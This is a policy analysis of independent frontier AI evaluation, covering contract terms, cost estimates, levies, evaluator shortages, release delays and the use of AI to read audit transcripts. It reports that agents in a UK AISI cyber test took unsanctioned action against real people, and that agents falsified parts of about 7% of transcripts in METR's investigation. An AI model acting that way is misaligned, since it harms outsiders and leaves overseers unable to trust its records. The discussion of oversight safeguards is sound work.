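*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that companies had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly across developers, and developers fund some of them. Embedding these groups would give them better evidence but also tie them more closely to the companies.

Some ties between an evaluator and a company are legal. An evaluator who has seen a company's training methods will have signed a confidentiality agreement, and may have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. That wait protects the company's secrets, and a similar wait before taking a job at the company itself would protect the evaluator's judgement. Both make it harder to recruit in a field with few experts. Other ties are social. Someone who works alongside a safety team for a year may come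 to share its view of which risks are serious. Rotating evaluators would help but would lose much of what they have learned. Having colleagues who work off site review the findings would preserve more of that knowledge.

Contract terms can reduce several kinds of dependence, but each term addresses a different one.

| Term | What the evaluator no longer depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
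| A right to publish, with narrow grounds for redaction | The company's willingness to let bad news out | The company removes the evidence and leaves a conclusion nobody can check |
| No veto, and no right to withdraw before publication | The company's approval of the final result | The company declines the next evaluation |
| Scope set by the evaluator | The company's choice of questions, dates and records | The evaluator doesn't know where to look |
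| Protection from retaliation: no lawsuits over good-faith work, and access and funding for a fixed term | The company's goodwill while the work lasts | The company doesn't renew the agreement |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a right to withdraw could persuade more companies to take part. Such a right could also recreate the selection problem from the best-of-ten example. Suppose a company hosts ten evaluations, four go badly, and it withdraws from those four before publication. The public would see only the six good reports. The paper's version of the clause would still require the company to disclose the purpose and dates of every evaluation, so readers could tell that four reports were missing. Any right to withdraw should require at least this disclosure.

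Control of scope is the term most relevant to the independence gap. If a company decides which records are in scope, an evaluator with a full right to publish can still miss the 1,000 discarded tasks. The evaluator could instead choose its own questions and request further records as they become relevant, so it wouldn't need unlimited access from the start. The company would have to give a specific reason for each refusal, and the evaluator could publish the refusals.

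Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest term to get right. A company can promise not to sue and can guarantee a year of access, but it can hardly promise to invite the same evaluator back indefinitely. The August investigators also worried, beyond their own next invitation, that a harsh report might discourage every developer from letting outsiders in. No contract with a single company can remove that worry while participation is voluntary. A law requiring access could. One version is the SAFE AI Act's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies.

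## What would each mechanism cost?

Even if a law gives evaluators access, someone has to pay for their time and computing power, and a developer may have to postpone a launch while they work. METR estimates that its investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Three investigators spent six days on site instead of the two days they had planned.

The computing probably cost more than the people. At an assumed rate of $1,500 to $4,000 a day each, the three specialists' time would have cost $90,000 to $240,000, even if they had all worked full-time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication. The $400,000 in credits is only a rough guide to the cost of other projects, because it covers one very large incident and the credits probably cost OpenAI less to supply than a customer would have paid for them.

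### Public budgets

In mid-2026 UK AISI listed funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. At about an eighth of that annual funding, CAISI's budget would be roughly £8 million.

California's official cost estimates for SB 813 are of limited use. In August 2026, an Assembly committee expected the bill to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the analyses collected by CalMatters. That version created a new state commission, but BSA notes that amendments on August 24 removed the commission. The Assembly's analysis of the amended text lists the cost as "Unknown", while a later Senate analysis still repeats the old figure.

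CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces an estimate that the auditor registry in AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) had already given the same figure for a simpler enrolment scheme. The estimate covers building the website, staffing the programme and handling complaints, but not the audits.

Auditors will pay some of this cost through annual fees, which the law caps at the reasonable cost of running the registry. If fees covered all of it and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, enough to keep small groups out. With 500 auditors, the fee would be $10,000 to $20,000. The state could also use general tax revenue to keep fees low.

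Virginia's study of independent verification is much cheaper. The General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for it. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a federal bill's cost only after a committee approves it, so a discussion draft like the SAFE AI Act wouldn't usually have an official estimate yet.

### Why cheap tests can mislead

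Testers can save money by limiting how much computing power an AI agent uses on each task. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that such limits can lead testers to underestimate what agents can do. In earlier cyber tests, it had found that larger computing budgets raised success rates, and that newer models gained more than older ones. A budget that was adequate for an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one. The institute also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

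More computing doesn't improve scores on every test. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a medical test, all the models reached their best scores within the standard budget. Extra computing helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code. The simulated attacks on a water system are tasks of this kind, so they are a bad place to save on computing.

UK AISI also compared the time human experts need for a task with the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that agents need for it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the relationship followed a power law, so each doubling of human time multiplies the tokens needed by the same factor. Test costs will therefore keep rising as evaluators move to longer tasks, unless tokens get cheaper at least as fast.

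Suppose a tester runs 100 water tasks with ten attempts at each. At $10 per attempt the test costs $10,000, and at $100 it costs $100,000. (Both prices are assumptions.)

### A budget for one release

Developers and testers usually keep their contracts confidential, so the public can't look up what an evaluation usually costs. Reliable prices for expert-written test sets are also hard to find. The budget below therefore rests mostly on assumptions, and true costs could fall outside its ranges.

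- **People.** A specialist's day costs $1,500 to $4,000. The upper figure comes from dividing UK AISI's budget by 100 technical staff and 220 working days, at $1.33 to the pound. It is probably too high, because the budget also pays for other staff and activities.
- **Computing.** An attempt at a task costs $10 to $100, and each task gets ten attempts.
- **Registration.** Writing, reviewing and later checking a protocol takes 10 to 30 days of work.
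- **Validation.** Three people work for four weeks, or five people for eight. They rerun 100 of the developer's tasks and run 100 new ones.
- **Sealed task bank.** Each of 2,000 tasks takes one to three days to write and check. Every release is tested on 400 of them, and precautions against leaks keep the number that need replacing to 40.
- **Audit of the organisation.** Eight people work for four months, or twenty for nine. The developer's own staff spend half as many days helping them. Computing costs at least as much as it did in METR's investigation.

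| Mechanism | Days of work | Computing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering one protocol | 10–30 | None | $15,000–$120,000 |
| Validating one existing test | 60–200 | $20,000–$200,000 | $110,000–$1 million |
| Building a sealed task bank, once | 2,000–6,000 | Not included | $3 million–$24 million |
| Using and refreshing the bank, per release | 60–180 | $40,000–$400,000 | $130,000–$1.1 million |
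| Auditing the organisation, per year | 960–5,700 | $400,000–$2 million | $1.8 million–$25 million |

Registration is too cheap for cost to be a good reason to skip it. The sealed bank is expensive to build, but many developers can share it. If it served 30 releases a year for three years, building it would add about $33,000 to $270,000 per release.

Leaks could greatly increase the cost of replacing tasks. If the developer kept a copy of all 400 tasks, replacing them would cost $600,000 to $4.8 million after every release, compared with $60,000 to $480,000 for 40. An agency could therefore spend several hundred thousand dollars per release on secure testing and still save money, even at the low end of these estimates.

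The audit line is based on work at about the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. They expect higher levels to cost more because both the auditor and the company must commit more staff. They also argue that the right level depends on how much harm a mistaken audit could do, so giving every company the most expensive audit would be wasteful.

### What levy would cover it?

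Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and every release needs tests for three kinds of risk, each with its own task bank. Registering, validating and running the tests, plus auditing each company annually, would cost about $35 million to $350 million a year. The total includes a third of the cost of building the three banks. UK AISI's entire budget, about $88 million at the same exchange rate, is within that range.

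The FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer gives a conservative estimate of the base for a levy. A company that barely met it would have spent $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and earned about $1.7 billion a year. Five such companies would together spend $16.7 billion a year and earn $8.3 billion.

| Levy on | Rate needed for $35 million | Rate needed for $350 million |
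|---|---|---|
| AI spending | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Revenue | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The rates would be lower if the companies spent more than those minimums. If the five spent three times as much, a levy of 0.07% to 0.7% of their AI spending would be enough.

Each possible base for a levy has drawbacks. A levy on total revenue would charge Google for its advertising business, while a levy on AI revenue would lead to disputes over which income counts. Spending on training tracks the development of new models more closely, but developers could move costs into other categories, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model for less money. Total AI spending, averaged over three years, would be harder to manipulate and fluctuate less from year to year.

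### The shortage of people

The same programme would need about 17,000 to 62,000 days of work a year, or roughly 75 to 280 full-time people, not counting the time developers' staff spend helping auditors. Only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on this kind of testing around the start of 2026, so the programme could occupy much of that workforce even though it would cost developers a small share of their spending.

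The shortage is less severe than this comparison suggests, because water engineers, biologists and security professionals could write many of the tasks without becoming full-time AI evaluators, and statisticians could review protocols. But those experts have other jobs, and if a regulator suddenly required all these checks, salaries would probably rise before the number of good evaluators did. A levy that starts a year or two before the requirements would give evaluators time to train people.

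### Delay

Delaying a release may cost a developer far more than testing. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, holding it back for four weeks would postpone about $150 million in sales, at least 150 times the cost of validating one test. Some customers would buy later, but others might choose a competitor. The public would also wait longer for any benefits, although a delay can give defenders time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit.

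An audit can take much longer than the time between model releases. By November 18, Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, about one every two weeks. Even an entry-level audit can take a few months. If every release had to wait for a new three-month audit, a company working at that pace would have about six more models ready before the first audit ended.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated monitoring would cover faster changes, such as a new setting that alters how the public service behaves.

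A rolling audit fits this arrangement because the auditor stays engaged between releases and can do most of the work early. In the water example, a validator could review the population of tasks, check the scorer and register the protocol while the model is still in training. Only the final test would have to wait for the finished model. If the test requires 4,000 five-hour attempts and the developer lets testers run 200 at once, it will take about 100 hours, or just over four days, plus time for scoring.

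That schedule depends on good access. The same test would take 83 days with ten attempts running at once. OpenAI gave METR's investigators unusually high limits on how quickly they could use its models, but incomplete records still delayed them. Regulators could reduce such delays by requiring companies to allow a minimum testing speed and hand over records by a deadline, so that auditors don't have to rush their conclusions because a company supplied data late.

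#### When a new model resembles an old one

The EU's code of practice lets developers skip outside evaluation of some models that are similarly safe to one already assessed, but small changes can add up. Suppose an assessed model solves 14% of the water tasks, the threshold for extra safeguards is 20%, and the rule exempts any model that gains no more than three points over its predecessor. Three exempt updates could raise the score to 23% without anyone running a full assessment.

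A better rule would compare each update with the last model that had a full assessment, so the second update in this example would already need a full assessment. The developer would also have to report changes that a short test might miss, such as new tools or weaker filters. The exemption would expire after a fixed time.

The short test needs enough tasks to detect the change that matters. With 100 randomly chosen tasks, a measured rate of 14% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect a three-point gain. With 400 tasks, the margin is still about 3.4 points. Giving both models the same tasks would help, because neither could score higher just by getting easier ones.

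### Smaller developers and open-weight models

A fixed audit fee is hardest on smaller companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could count as large with about $333 million a year in AI spending but only $17 million in revenue. An audit costing $1.8 million to $25 million would take 11% to 150% of that revenue. For a company at the minimum for very large developers, the same audit would take 0.1% to 1.5% of revenue. The bill would require only a narrower compliance audit of the smaller company, which should cost less, but the smaller company would still pay a larger share of its revenue.

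The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of SB 813 on similar grounds. It feared that separate state rules would raise compliance costs and that small and medium-sized businesses might not have the resources to deal with several audit systems. The final law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor, which removes the most direct burden. But customers could still start demanding audits, and the law lets IVOs charge reasonable market rates to the companies they assess.

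The cost of audits could also depend on who may perform them. The California Board of Accountancy warned that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would probably lead to inconsistent audits, differing costs and overlapping regulation. The final law exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms from some requirements if they meet certain conditions, which should reduce the overlap.

Regulators could help smaller developers by charging them in proportion to their AI spending and letting them use public tests for free. States could accept one another's audits. Exempting every small company would be riskier, because a company with modest revenue can still release a dangerous model.

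Open-weight models, which anyone can download, need different treatment. Their developers may earn little from them directly, so a levy on revenue would raise little money. Evaluators can run a released model on their own computers without the developer's permission, which makes later checks cheaper and more independent. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, so evaluators have to run the most important tests before release.

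Existing tests may cover much of what open-weight models can do. On UK AISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026 and was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. An agency that had already built tests for those closed models could reuse them, so the open-weight developer would wait a short time instead of paying for a new test. The tests would have to measure what the model can do without safeguards, since users can remove safeguards from open-weight models.

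### The security cost of more testers

Every additional organisation with access to a model or a secret test could leak it. If each of ten organisations independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Those thefts make developers' worries reasonable, but they also show that keeping everything in-house doesn't guarantee security.

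Testing itself can cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as it does to find out what models can do. Its security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data leaving the institute's systems.

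Developers have had similar accidents, so this isn't a reason to leave all testing to them, but it does mean that a small evaluator shouldn't have to build a secure test environment on its own. A levy could pay for shared facilities where evaluators run their tests while the weights stay on the developer's machines. For the most sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read them, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That limits leaks but leaves fewer people able to check the conclusion.

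### Can AI make audits cheaper?

METR's investigators relied on AI to read most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. If a person needed half a day per transcript, reading the transcripts alone would take 650 days and cost about $1 million to $2.6 million. The actual bill for credits, which also covered experiments, was $400,000.

The saving came with a loss of confidence in the investigation. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the use of "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". TNW also pointed out that the company under investigation supplied both the tool and the money.

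METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the falsification it saw was small in scale. Even a fully independent model could repeat the false entries as fact if it only summarises transcripts. Auditors therefore also need logs that the agents can't alter.

An audit could keep most of the saving by having people check a sample of the AI's work. After the AI marks suspicious transcripts, people could read 100 random transcripts from the rest, at a cost of $75,000 to $200,000. If they find no problems, they can state with 95% confidence that the AI missed problems in no more than about 3% of the unmarked transcripts. Adding transcripts with known problems to the set the AI reads would show more directly how many it catches, including rare kinds that a random sample might not contain.

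Those checks reveal errors, but they don't make the auditor independent of the company that supplies the model. Using another developer's model, paid for from the levy, would help. But a model several months behind the frontier may miss deception by a stronger one, so auditors might still want the audited company's model to read the transcripts too. People would then examine the transcripts on which the two models disagree and a sample of those on which they agree.
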